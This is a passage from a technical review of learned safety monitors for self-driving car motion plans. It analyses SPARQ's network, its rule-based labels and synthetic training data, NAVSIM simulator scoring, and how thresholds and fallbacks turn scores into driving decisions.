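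The next layers use *attention*, which updates each embedding with a weighted mixture of others, using weights that the network computes. Self-attention relates the points of the candidate plan to one another, and cross-attention relates them to the ego's history, the other road users, the map and the monitor's message. For example, when updating the embedding for the ego's planned position in two seconds, the network might give a large weight to a missed pedestrian near that spot and almost none to a parked car behind the ego.

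Comparing every embedding with every other is slow. A scene with 50 elements at 20 moments each has 1,000 embeddings and a million pairs. SPARQ alternates between two smaller operations. One compares the moments of each element ($50 \times 20^2 = 20{,}000$ pairs), and the other compares the elements at each moment ($20 \times 50^2 = 50{,}000$ pairs). Together they make 70,000 comparisons, about a fourteenth of the full number. The drawback is that information about a pedestrian at one moment takes two operations to reach the ego's plan at another.

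A decoder applies self-attention again, and a small final network reduces the result to three numbers, one for each of the classes *safe*, *risky* and *safety-critical*. The class with the highest number is the verdict. SPARQ does not generate trajectories, so if the verdict is bad, the surrounding software picks a replacement from other plans that SPARQ has scored.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested how the network's classification depends on the message by moving an imaginary missed agent across the map of one scene. The network classed the plan as safety-critical when the agent was close to the ego vehicle and as safe when the agent was at the edge of the map. This is some evidence that the network uses the message sensibly, although many simpler methods would also react to distance. Comparing the network's classification with the rule program's at every position would have been more informative,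 because it would have shown where the network misplaces the boundary between safe and safety-critical.

### Seven ranked rules

The training labels come from a planner that Veer, Leung and colleagues published in 2023. It builds a tree of possible trajectories, computes a reward $R$ for each branch and chooses the branch with the highest reward. Chakraborty and colleagues use its reward to score plans. The reward depends on seven rules, in decreasing order of importance:

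1. Avoid collisions.
2. Stay on the road.
3. Obey traffic lights.
4. Keep to the speed limit.
5. Make progress.
6. Stay near the centre line of the planned route.
7. Stay aligned with that centre line.

Each rule is a formula in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. A collision rule could require the gap between the ego and every other road user to stay above zero until the plan ends. A program can check such a condition without human judgement.

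The ranking settles conflicts between rules. If the ego can avoid a collision only by exceeding the speed limit, the plan that speeds gets a higher reward than the plan that obeys the limit and crashes. The SPARQ paper describes the reward in words and refers to Veer and colleagues for the formula, but a simple sum can illustrate the principle:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{7}2^{\,8-i}\,b_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the plan satisfies rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. Avoiding collisions is worth 128 points, staying on the road 64, and so on down to 2 points for alignment. Each rule is worth more than all the lower ones combined, so a plan with a collision always scores lower than one without. A plan that satisfies every rule scores 254.

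Chakraborty and colleagues call a plan safe if its reward is above 225, risky between 150 and 225, and safety-critical below 150. With the illustrative weights, these limits give plausible results:

| Rules the plan breaks | Illustrative reward | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 254 | Safe |
| Speed limit | 238 | Safe |
| Traffic light | 222 | Risky |
| Staying on the road | 190 | Risky |
| Staying on the road, traffic light | 158 | Risky |
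| Staying on the road, traffic light, speed limit | 142 | Safety-critical |
| Collision | 126 | Safety-critical |

One of the paper's examples fits this pattern. The ego vehicle is boxed in between a kerb and another car, and the replacement plan leaves the road to get past a missed agent. The network classifies that plan as risky, the same class as in the table.

If the real reward resembles this one, a speeding plan can count as safe, and a plan can be safety-critical without causing a collision. A monitor's recall for the safety-critical class would then differ from its recall for collisions. The list also has a single rule for all collisions, so it ranks striking a pedestrian as no more serious than scraping a parked car.

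These are consequences of the chosen reward, and the method could use a different one. Chakraborty and colleagues mention time to collision and distance to the nearest road user as alternatives. They chose the ranked rules because these combine several aspects of safety in one number. A distance would be easier to interpret, but it would give a perfect score to a plan that runs a red light at an empty junction.

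### From a recorded scene to a labelled plan

The raw material is the Las Vegas part of nuPlan, a public collection of recorded city driving. Since the recordings don't come with labelled perception failures, Chakraborty and colleagues create them by editing the scenes. Their Algorithm 1 does this as follows:

1. The program picks a recorded scene and lists the road users in it.
2. It draws a random location for the perception failure.
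3. If there are road users near that location, it picks one of them and deletes it from a copy of the scene. The copy becomes the perceived scene, and the original becomes the monitored scene.
4. If nobody is near, the original becomes the perceived scene instead. The program adds an invented road user to a copy, which becomes the monitored scene.
5. The planner produces a tree of plans in the perceived scene, without knowledge of the missed agent.
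6. The rule program scores these plans in the monitored scene and converts each reward into a class.
7. The program stores the perceived scene, the missed agent's state, the plans and their labels.

Suppose a recording shows a cyclist ahead of the ego. With the cyclist deleted, the lane is empty, and many of the planner's plans go straight through the place where the cyclist was. The rule program puts the cyclist back and detects a collision in those plans. Other branches of the same tree may turn or slow down, and these get better labels. The network therefore learns from good and bad plans for the same scene, and it has to use the plan to distinguish them.

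Chakraborty and colleagues prefer deleting a road user to inventing one, and generate failures near existing road users where they can. When they delete a cyclist, the monitored scene is still the original recording, in which everyone had already reacted to the cyclist. An invented cyclist would appear in traffic that had not reacted to one, so the car behind might be driving at a speed and distance that no driver would choose with a cyclist directly ahead.

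One step of the printed algorithm could mislead anyone who wants to repeat the work. When other road users are present but none is near the random location, the algorithm copies the state of one of them and adds a new road user with that state. Taken literally, this places the new road user on top of the existing one, which would hardly change the label. According to the paper's description of its data and the project page by Chakraborty and colleagues, the new road user is placed at the random location instead. Perhaps the program copies only the speed and heading.

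The random location comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the unit were the metre and the ego stood at the origin, 99% of the failures would lie within about three metres of its centre, mostly inside or touching the car. The program presumably works in scaled coordinates, but the paper gives neither the scale nor the distance that counts as "near". Both affect how many training examples contain a dangerous failure and how many contain a harmless one.

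The project page also uses the names differently. There, the planner works with the "monitored" scene, and the rule program scores the plans in the "GT" (ground-truth) scene. The procedure is otherwise the same.

### The class limits and the training run

Chakraborty and colleagues chose the limits of 150 and 225 after looking at the distribution of rewards in their data. This is a reasonable way to find gaps between groups of plans, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a plan with a reward of 149 is on the road. Changing the rules or their weights would require new limits and new training.

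The classes have an order that ordinary classification ignores. The usual training penalty, *cross-entropy*, depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class. If a plan is safety-critical and the network gives that class a probability of 0.3, the penalty is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ whether the remaining 0.7 goes to "risky" or to "safe", although calling the plan safe is the worse mistake. The first version of the paper by Chakraborty and colleagues mentions only standard supervised learning, and neither version describes an extra penalty for the worse mistake. Predicting the reward itself, which they mention as an option, would preserve the order, because an estimate of 240 for a true reward of 120 is further off than an estimate of 180.

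The data consist of two sets of 60,000 recorded scenes. The program created about 25 failures per scene in one set and one per scene in the other, for a total of around 1.5 million monitored scenes. Training went through the data 25 times in batches of 256 and took about two days on one NVIDIA RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. If each item in a batch is one monitored scene, training made roughly 146,000 updates, at a little over a second each.

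This required few resources by the standards of autonomous driving, and no human labelling. But the figure of 1.5 million overstates the variety, because the scenes come from at most 120,000 moments of real traffic in a single city, and 25 versions of the same moment share the same streets, ego and nearly all road users. These versions mainly train the network on how the location of a missed agent affects a plan, which matters most for the monitor, and add little about unusual junctions or behaviour.

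All training plans also come from the same type of planner. Chakraborty and colleagues write that SPARQ can work with any other planner once trained. The network accepts any trajectory in the right format, but they used only their own trajectory generator in their experiments, so they did not test whether the scores stay accurate for plans with a different shape.

### A rule applied to a forecast

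The rule program checks for collisions over the next few seconds using the lane-keeping and constant-velocity forecasts of where everyone will be, not the recording. A "safety-critical" label for a predicted collision therefore means that the plan would lead to a collision if the forecasts came true.

The forecasts can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a pedestrian is 2.8 m from the ego's lane and walks towards it at 1.4 m/s, while the ego is 20 m away and plans to continue at 10 m/s. Both would reach the same spot in two seconds, so the rule program predicts a collision. In the recording the pedestrian may well stop at the kerb, as most people would, but the label stays the same. If she is instead standing at the kerb and steps out a second later, her current speed is zero, so the forecast keeps her on the pavement, and a plan that would hit her can be labelled "safe". The network is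 trained on both labels as if they were correct.

Forecasts for vehicles have similar problems. A lane-keeping forecast never includes a sudden lane change, which is one way a missed car becomes dangerous. Chakraborty and colleagues also don't specify whether a forecast car brakes for a slower one ahead. If it doesn't, the rule program could report a rear-end collision whenever the ego vehicle slows down in front of another car, and the network would learn to rate braking as unsafe.

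This simple forecast does not match the developers' other descriptions of the method. The SPARQ paper says in its introduction that the safety monitor accounts for uncertain predictions of other road users, and later that SPARQ takes a "probabilistic approach" to their behaviour. Chakraborty also calls the approach probabilistic in *Enhancing Safety of Robotic Systems with Perception Enabled Components*, a later overview of research by SPARQ's first author. But the method section describes a single forecast for each road user, with no range of possible futures. The method section is better evidence of what the program did because it describes the program's steps.

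SPARQ therefore differs from the 2023 pipeline in more than speed. The earlier pipeline sampled many futures, while SPARQ's training target is easier to compute and contains less information. The developers could have trained the same network on scores averaged over many futures, which would have required more computation to produce the training data but would not have slowed the monitor.

The recorded future would not be a perfect label either, because the other drivers were reacting to what the ego vehicle actually did. If the candidate plan cuts in front of a car, the recording can't show whether its driver would have braked. A forecast at least provides a prediction for every plan, including plans that nobody drove.

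The same group's later paper, *Safety Evaluation of Motion Plans Using Trajectory Predictors as Forward Reachable Set* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2025), uses a learned predictor to compute the area that another road user is likely to occupy. It then enlarges the area until it contains the positions that road users actually reached in recorded driving, up to an error rate that the designer chooses. A plan is unsafe if it enters such an area. This method uses recorded driving to correct the forecast, whereas SPARQ's labels take the forecast as given.

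The 90% accuracy and recall that Chakraborty and colleagues report for SPARQ therefore measure how well the network reproduces the rule program on scenes it has not trained on. A network could match every label and still miss a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The result still has some value because many dangerous plans, such as driving straight through a stationary car, are dangerous under any sensible forecast. The labels are least reliable when the danger depends on someone changing speed or direction.

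### Two abstracts for the same paper

Public descriptions of the SPARQ paper's experiments conflict. The abstract by Chakraborty and colleagues on NVIDIA's publication page, which is labeled "ICRA 2025" after a robotics conference, describes tests in two simulators, CARLA and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, including closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. The abstract reports that SPARQ made a planner five times safer while reducing its performance by only 10%, and that a network trained entirely in simulation improved safety by 10% on the nuPlan recordings from Las Vegas.

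Both versions of the preprint describe a different study from the one in NVIDIA's abstract. Their network is trained on 1.5 million edited nuPlan recordings and tested on other recordings from the same collection, so it cannot be the network that NVIDIA's abstract describes as trained entirely in simulation. Neither version reports experiments in CARLA or Isaac Sim, or a fivefold gain. When a plan is unsafe, the car in NVIDIA's abstract switches to a fallback policy, while the network in the preprint's abstract recommends a corrected plan.

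The project page has the preprint's abstract and the note "Submitted to ICRA 2025". Chakraborty lists the paper as accepted by the conference and mentions no simulator tests. These sources make the nuPlan account more likely, but they all come from the same developers, and the paper's acceptance does not show which experiments are in the final version. The text published in the conference proceedings is the authoritative source for that.

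The nuPlan study is much better documented than NVIDIA's experiments. Its preprint gives the rules, the data procedure, the class limits and a table of results. NVIDIA's page gives only a summary. It does not define "safety" or "performance", name the planner or state how many drives were compared. A fivefold gain could mean a fall from 50 collisions to 10 in a large test or from 5 to 1 in a small one. The figure should not count as evidence that SPARQ prevents collisions until a full description of the experiments supports it.

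## Simulated driving as the source of safety labels

SPARQ's labels come from rules applied to a traffic forecast. A driving simulator can label a plan more directly, by moving a virtual car along it and recording what happens. Many learned scorers and risk critics get their training targets this way, so errors in the simulated traffic become errors in their safety scores.

### How a simulator scores a plan

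Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, describe a public benchmark that scores four-second plans in recorded scenes. A controller steers a simple model of the car along the plan, correcting its course ten times a second. The description in *FlowR2A* (2026), a paper on a planner that uses these scores as rewards, puts the output at 41 states of the car, 0.1 seconds apart. From these states the program computes five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

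- *No at-fault collision* (NC) is 0 if the ego hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the ego is standing still.
- *Drivable area compliance* (DAC) is 0 if the ego leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- *Time to collision* (TTC) is 0 if at any step the ego would hit another vehicle within a set time by continuing straight at its current speed.
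- *Ego progress* (EP) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based reference planner covers without a collision.
- *Comfort* (C) is 0 if the car accelerates too hard or changes its acceleration too abruptly.

The total, called the PDM score, multiplies the two most serious checks by a weighted average of the others:

$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

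Suppose a plan takes the ego 18 m along its route while the reference planner manages 24 m, so EP is 0.75. If nothing goes wrong, the score is $(5\times0.75+5+2)/12=0.90$. Other outcomes change it as follows:

| Outcome | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers 18 m without trouble | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Covers 18 m but gets too close to the car ahead | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 |
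| Covers 18 m but leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers 18 m but hits a car | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers 24 m but gets too close to the car ahead | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stands still | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |

The last two plans get the same score, although one nearly causes a crash and the other makes no progress. The total can therefore grade driving but doesn't measure danger, so a monitor would do better to use NC, DAC and TTC separately.

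The labels also contain errors from the recordings. Dauner and colleagues removed scenes in which the human driver's path scored below 0.8, partly because inaccurate object boxes can make good driving score badly. In the recordings that *Making the World React Realistically* (2026) uses as its reference, overlapping boxes alone produce a collision rate of 3.5%. A later version of NAVSIM ignores any offence that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This removes many false labels, but plans that copy a human mistake can also go unpenalized.

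### Replayed, rule-following and learned traffic

A sub-score such as NC depends on how other road users move while the ego follows its plan. The first version of NAVSIM uses the simplest way to simulate them, *log replay*, in which they all repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego does. *FlowR2A* calls this closed-loop because a controller keeps correcting the car's course, whereas the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls it open-loop because the planner plans only once and the scene never responds to the ego. The survey's term is clearer for judging a safety label, since log replay leaves out other drivers' reactions.

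Other simulators move vehicles by simple rules. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024) describes the nuPlan simulator, which uses the *Intelligent Driver Model* to make each vehicle follow the centre of its lane and adjust its speed to the vehicle ahead. The paper reports that this reduces false collisions and lets a scene run for longer before it becomes unrealistic. However, the simulator still replays the recorded motion of pedestrians and cyclists, because their behaviour is hard to model. A label from "reactive" traffic may therefore still assume that pedestrians do not react to the car, and missed pedestrians are among the most dangerous cases for a monitor.

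A third option is to train a network on recorded driving and use it to control the other vehicles. These vehicles can then change lanes or steer around the ego, which vehicles following the nuPlan rules can't do.

### A braking ego and a replayed follower

Replaying recorded traffic can make a cautious plan end in a collision, because the replayed cars don't react to the ego. Suppose the ego and a car 12 m behind it both drive at 10 m/s in a recording, and the candidate plan slows the ego gently, at 2 m/s². After $t$ seconds the ego is $t^2$ metres behind its recorded position. The replayed car keeps its speed and hits the ego after about 3.5 seconds, inside the four-second window. A real driver who reacted after one second and braked at 3 m/s² would never come closer than 9 m.

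NAVSIM avoids this false label by not penalising the ego vehicle when it is hit from behind. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the score therefore gives little weight to anything behind the car. A plan that brakes hard for no reason in front of a tailgating lorry could keep a perfect collision sub-score.

The way other traffic is simulated can greatly affect the results. In *SimNet* (2021), when a learned model controlled the traffic instead of replaying it, the same planner's rear collisions fell from 60 to 2, while front collisions stayed at 2. But cases in which the ego was too passive rose from 32 to 124. The planner had learned to wait for a slight movement of the car behind before setting off. Replay hid this fault because that car always moved as recorded. Followers are also common. In *OnCue* (2026), 109 of 148 encounters from recorded traffic involved a vehicle following the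 ego. *OnCue* therefore added tests in which the follower could brake after a delay of 0.1 or 1 second.

Booher and colleagues trained and tested CIMRL on Nuro's own data without reactive traffic. They write that a policy can't be expected to reach zero collisions under these conditions, because any small departure from the recording can lead to a collision later, even if the ego drives optimally. These false collisions affect the test results. If the training cost includes them, the risk critic will also overestimate the risk of slowing down in front of another car, and a monitor using that critic may reject plans it should prefer.

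Replay can also make a dangerous plan look safe. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ego vehicle that cuts in narrowly ahead of another car. The replayed car continues as recorded, but a real driver might brake suddenly or swerve into someone else.

Reactive traffic doesn't always reduce collisions either. In one test, *REINS* (2026) switched recorded motorway vehicles within 50 m of the ego to car-following rules once they interacted with it. The collision rate rose from 6.1% to 6.9% for the paper's own planner and from 12.8% to 15.4% for a competing planner. Perhaps the recorded drivers had left room for the ego in ways the rules don't reproduce.

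### How well simulated drivers react

A learned traffic model can match recordings closely and still react badly when the ego vehicle does something new. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compared several models on scenes in which the ego departs from its recorded path. All of them produced far fewer collisions with the ego than replay did. However, three models that fitted the recorded paths well had many more collisions once the ego behaved differently, probably because they learned by imitation and had seen few examples of such behaviour.

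Other traffic models react too strongly. *Making the World React Realistically* finds that existing models start to react at about the right time but with the wrong force. In one leading system, World Engine, the median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 m/s², compared with 2.3 m/s² in recorded driving. Such traffic could make the labels too lenient, because a plan that cuts in dangerously is labeled safe whenever the simulated driver behind brakes hard enough to avoid a collision.

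The choice of traffic can change which planner looks better. In *nuPlan-R* (2025), a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 75.2 and a learned one, Diffusion-Planner, scored 68.8 on a set of hard scenes with rule-following traffic. With learned traffic, Diffusion-Planner scored 75.7 and PDM-Closed 67.3. On another set of scenes in *MDG* (2025), switching from replayed to rule-following traffic lowered Diffusion-Planner's score by seven points and PDM-Closed's by less than one. Diffusion-Planner may do better in traffic that resembles the human driving it learned from, or the learned traffic in *nuPlan-R* may suit it because that traffic also comes from a diffusion model.

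### Networks that predict the simulator's scores

A simulator can use the true positions and movements of everyone in a recording, which a car on the road does not have. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, therefore trained a network to predict the simulator's sub-scores from camera and lidar data. Their method has four steps:

1. They sampled 700,000 trajectories from recorded driving and grouped them into 8,192 representative ones, each four seconds long.
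2. They simulated each of these trajectories in every training scene and stored the sub-scores. For NAVSIM's roughly 103,000 training scenes, this comes to about 840 million simulated plans.
3. They trained the network to predict all these sub-scores, along with how closely each trajectory resembles what the human driver did.
4. In use, the planner combines the predictions into a cost and chooses the trajectory with the lowest one.

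With $S$ for each predicted value and $w$ for adjustable weights, the cost is

$$-\big[w_1\ln S_{\text{human}}+w_2\ln S_{\text{NC}}+w_3\ln S_{\text{DAC}}+w_4\ln(5S_{\text{TTC}}+2S_{\text{C}}+5S_{\text{EP}})\big]$$

As with SPARQ, the labels depend on information that the network does not receive, and the score covers only the plan itself.

The experiments support predicting the sub-scores separately. On NAVSIM, where papers multiply the scores by 100, a similar planner trained only to imitate people scored 80.9. Adding predicted sub-scores raised this to 83.0, and tuning the weights and including progress raised it to 86.5. When the network learned the total score instead, the planner scored only 80.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the irregular distribution of that score. They also tried using the objects the car had detected to help select trajectories. On a smaller set of 4,096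 trajectories, this raised the imitation planner's score from 79.7 to 79.9, while predicting the sub-scores gave 82.6. This suggests that a learned score can work better than rules applied to the detected objects when perception is imperfect.

The formula applies to single plans, not to average sub-scores. Putting Hydra-MDP's average sub-scores into it gives 83.9 instead of the reported 86.5, because several failures often occur in the same scene. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against this calculation.

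A combination of three larger versions of Hydra-MDP won the first NAVSIM competition in 2024, and later planners have improved on it. DriveSuprim (2025) scores 93.5, *SparseDriveV2* (2026) scores 92.0, and the planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores 94.6 with extra training data. The human drivers' recorded paths score 94.8, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best planners.

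### A critic for camera-only driving

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) at Toyota trained a critic whose values also cover what happens after the current step. The critic takes in camera images and the car's speed and steering, and outputs a Q-value for each trajectory in a fixed set. They used *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the network learns from a stored collection of drives and never tries out new actions.

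The drives come from NeuroNCAP, a simulator that generates realistic camera images from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving. To obtain failures as well as successes, Noguchi and Yamamoto added random noise to the plans of imitation-trained planners and also used a planner that picked trajectories at random. The critic learns from these drives by one-step Bellman backups. Its reward includes a penalty for differing from an expert-like trajectory and a large penalty for a collision or for leaving the road or the route. A low Q-value can therefore mean either an expected crash or an unusual way of driving. A safety monitor would need a separate critic trained only on the safety penalties, like the risk critic in Recovery RL.

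A more serious weakness of offline training for a monitor is that the data contain no outcome for most trajectories in most situations, and the critic may greatly overestimate the value of these untested trajectories. Noguchi and Yamamoto reduce the danger by training the driving policy to stay close to trajectories interpolated from expert drives, but this does not directly correct the critic. Engineers who used the critic to check a different planner would be scoring plans that the critic's own policy was trained to avoid, and an overestimated value could let a dangerous plan through.

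### Choosing a plan and vetoing one

Hydra-MDP and the Toyota system score many trajectories to choose one, whereas a monitor has to decide whether a single plan is acceptable. If a scorer's final scores are all 0.2 too high, it will still choose the same plan, but a monitor with the same error and a fixed threshold would start accepting plans it should reject.

Choosing between plans also allows trade-offs that a veto should prevent. Suppose plan A has no predicted risk of collision and an EP of 0.75, while plan B has an EP of 1 but predicted NC and TTC scores of 0.9, and the plans are otherwise equal. With $w_2=0.5$ and $w_4=5$, both within the ranges that Li and colleagues report, the terms that differ add up to −11.87 for A and −12.16 for B. The planner would choose B, which has the lower total, because its extra progress outweighs the predicted danger.

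The NAVSIM formula allows a similar trade-off. If B has a 10% chance of a collision and otherwise drives perfectly, its expected score is $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.90$, about the same as A's certain 0.90. Although a crash scores zero, averaging over many scenes means that a small risk of one lowers the score only moderately. A monitor could instead use only the predicted collision sub-score and reject any plan for which it falls below, for example, 0.99.

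A planner's own scorer is also a poor check on the trajectory it selects. In Hydra-MDP, all the scores depend on the same perception network, so they share its errors. Choosing the best of 8,192 scores also favours trajectories that the network has overrated by chance, and scoring the chosen trajectory again with the same network would give the same inflated score.

### Agreement with closed-loop driving

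Several studies have tested whether planners that score well on short plans also drive well in closed loop. Dauner and colleagues compared 151 planners on 396 scenes. The closed-loop score from the nuPlan simulator agreed better with the NAVSIM score for short plans than with an older measure based on distance from the human driver's path. Most of their closed-loop tests also used replayed traffic, but switching to rule-following vehicles made little difference to the agreement.

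*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage. The planner first makes a plan from the recorded scene, then plans again from several positions near the one the human driver reached four seconds later. The camera images for these positions come from a 3D reconstruction of the scene. Positions closest to the end of the first plan count most, and the final score is the product of the two stages' scores. Other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model in both stages. The second stage exposes failures that testing a single plan can miss. On the public test, the collision sub-score of the *Driving on Registers* planner fell from 99.1 in the first stage to 92.3 in the second.

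Cao and colleagues tested the method on 83 planners, using 244 recorded starting points and 4,164 synthetic ones, and compared its scores with those from eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89 with two stages and 0.83 with one. Squaring these gives the share of variation in closed-loop scores that each version accounts for, about 80% with two stages and 70% with one. The two-stage version needs an average of 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop drive needs 80.

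The test conditions favour high agreement. NAVSIM's score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two measure mostly the same things. Ten of the 83 planners hold a constant speed or acceleration, and including these weak planners makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlations also use each planner's average score over many scenes. If replay mislabelled one safe plan in twenty as a collision for every planner, the planners' ranking would barely change, but a monitor trained on the individual labels would learn all the errors.

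Wang and colleagues at Bosch compared NAVSIM with a less similar test, Bench2Drive. It runs 220 short routes with reactive traffic in CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated streets. Its Driving Score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Using published results for eight planners, Wang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM's score and the Driving Score, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.83 for NAVSIM's progress sub-score alone and only 0.45 for its collision sub-score. With eight planners, a correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance.

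The weak result for collisions has two likely causes. All eight planners have collision sub-scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little difference to compare. The Driving Score also depends heavily on finishing the route, so it is not a direct measure of safety. Six of the eight planners show how the measures diverge:

| Planner | Collision sub-score | Progress | NAVSIM score | Driving Score |
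|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

SafeDrive has the best collision sub-score but a lower Driving Score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to excessive caution, which they say brings penalties for slow driving. Their data do not fit this explanation well. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than either Hydra-NeXt or VADv2, and the version of the Driving Score in this comparison does not penalise slow driving, which is reported separately. Some of the gap may be noise, since repeated runs of the same planner in CARLA can differ by about five points. The planners also use different sensors and image networks, so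 the comparison can't isolate what a better collision sub-score contributes to safe driving.

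## From a score to a decision: reject, replace or fall back

A safety score changes nothing until a rule turns it into an instruction for the controller. The basic rule has four steps, which the car repeats in every planning cycle:

1. Score the candidate plan.
2. If the score passes the threshold, send the plan to the controller.
3. If it fails, score a set of alternative plans, discard those that also fail, and send one of the rest to the controller.
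4. If none is left, use the fallback.

The first two steps need only a yes-or-no answer about one plan. The third is harder because the monitor determines what the car does, and an error can replace the rejected plan with a dangerous one.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the monitor outputs the probability $p$ that a plan is unsafe. Let $M$ be the cost of following an unsafe plan and $F$ the cost of rejecting a safe one. Rejecting is the better choice if $pM > (1-p)F$, or

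$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a danger is 50 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the monitor should reject any plan with more than about a 2% chance of being unsafe. SPARQ picks the class with the highest probability, which ignores this difference in harm. A plan with 45% for "safe", 15% for "risky" and 40% for "safety-critical" would count as safe. Engineers could set a lower rejection threshold for the safety-critical class without retraining the network, but they would have to tune it on test scenes because SPARQ's probabilities are not probabilities of a collision.

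A closed-loop test of *AutoAgent0* on 34 routes in the CARLA simulator measured how the threshold affects driving. The system's verifier uses fixed rules rather than a learned Q-function and combines the results into a score like NAVSIM's, with lane keeping in place of comfort. The collision counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Collisions | Routes that ran out of time | Successful routes |
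|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 (default) | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The default threshold of 0.43 is justified because it rejects any plan that gets zero on two of the three terms for time to collision, progress and lane keeping. Such a plan can't score above 5/12, or 0.417. The strictest threshold prevented every collision but left the car stranded on a third of the routes. Raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.45 should have reduced collisions, but they rose from 2 to 5, so chance probably explains some of the differences between thresholds. The test supports a moderate threshold, but not 0.43 in particular.

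A monitor can also use several thresholds, so that a slight risk does not trigger a drastic response. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis by Chen and Nan (2026), tests this on simulated robots. Their system leaves low-risk actions unchanged and makes a small correction at moderate risk. A separate recovery network takes over only if the estimated collision risk is high and the robot is both close to an obstacle and moving towards it. The share of runs with a collision fell from 70% to zero in a task where a robot arm reaches past an obstacle, but only from 65% to 41% in a large maze.

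One detail of their rule would be risky in a car. The system accepts a small correction only if it lowers the estimated collision risk by a set margin. If no correction does, the robot carries out the original action, even though the monitor has flagged it. A car should instead respond more strongly, such as by braking.

### SPARQ's plan repair

SPARQ does most of the third step in advance by scoring about 256 plans, including the candidate, in one batch. If the candidate fails, the alternatives already have scores. The alternatives can come from the car's own planner or from a separate generator. Chakraborty and colleagues used one that quickly builds a tree of drivable trajectories on a graphics card.

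If the candidate plan is safe, the car keeps it. Otherwise the software replaces it with a plan from the safe class, which Chakraborty and colleagues call *plan repair*. They do not specify which safe plan it should pick. With only three classes, dozens of plans may tie for the top one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) shows how such ties can lower the quality of a language model's selected answer. In its example, a judge gives four answers the same top score, so the choice between them is random and the expected quality is 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer. In a car, the planner's own ranking could break the tie, for example by favouring the safe plan that makes the most progress.

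In the first of the two repairs that the paper describes, the candidate plan would have hit an agent that the car had not detected, and SPARQ classed the plan as safety-critical. The software replaced it with a lane change to the left, which SPARQ classed as safe. A lane change to the right would also have been dangerous because another car was there, and SPARQ did not class it as safe. The network's classifications therefore reflected both the undetected agent and the traffic that the car had already detected.

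The second is the boxed-in car described earlier, for which SPARQ found no safe plan and the software chose the risky one that left the road, avoiding the predicted collision. A stricter check based on reachable sets rejected this plan and accepted only a complete stop. With the illustrative rule weights used earlier, a stop that breaks only the progress rule would score 246 and count as safe. Perhaps the batch contained no plan that stopped in time, or SPARQ scored one wrongly, or the real reward penalises standing still more heavily. Designers can rule out the first possibility by always adding a full-braking plan to the batch.

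The developers chose these two examples. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report how often repaired plans were safe, so the examples show what repair can do but not how reliable it is.

### When every plan fails

Chakraborty and colleagues add on the project page that the software returns the least risky plan if SPARQ finds no safe one, so the car receives a plan even if all 256 are safety-critical. This makes sense if a collision is unavoidable and some plans would lead to a less severe one, but SPARQ's rule list treats all collisions alike.

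*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a study of robot policies, uses a stricter condition. The robot switches to a fallback only if a simulation predicts that every candidate is unsafe and that the fallback will cause fewer violations. The second requirement guards against braking into a worse situation. But both predictions rely on the same simulation, so an error there can block the fallback too.

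*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes four fallbacks in a fixed order: stop, reverse to the last position from which an acceptable action existed, search again with more candidates, and call a human operator. It also recommends publishing a robot's collision rate together with how often it uses a fallback, because a robot can avoid collisions by constantly stopping. The order would need to change for driving, because reversing is rarely possible in traffic and searching for a better plan might be preferable to stopping on a motorway.

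### CIMRL's choice between two policies

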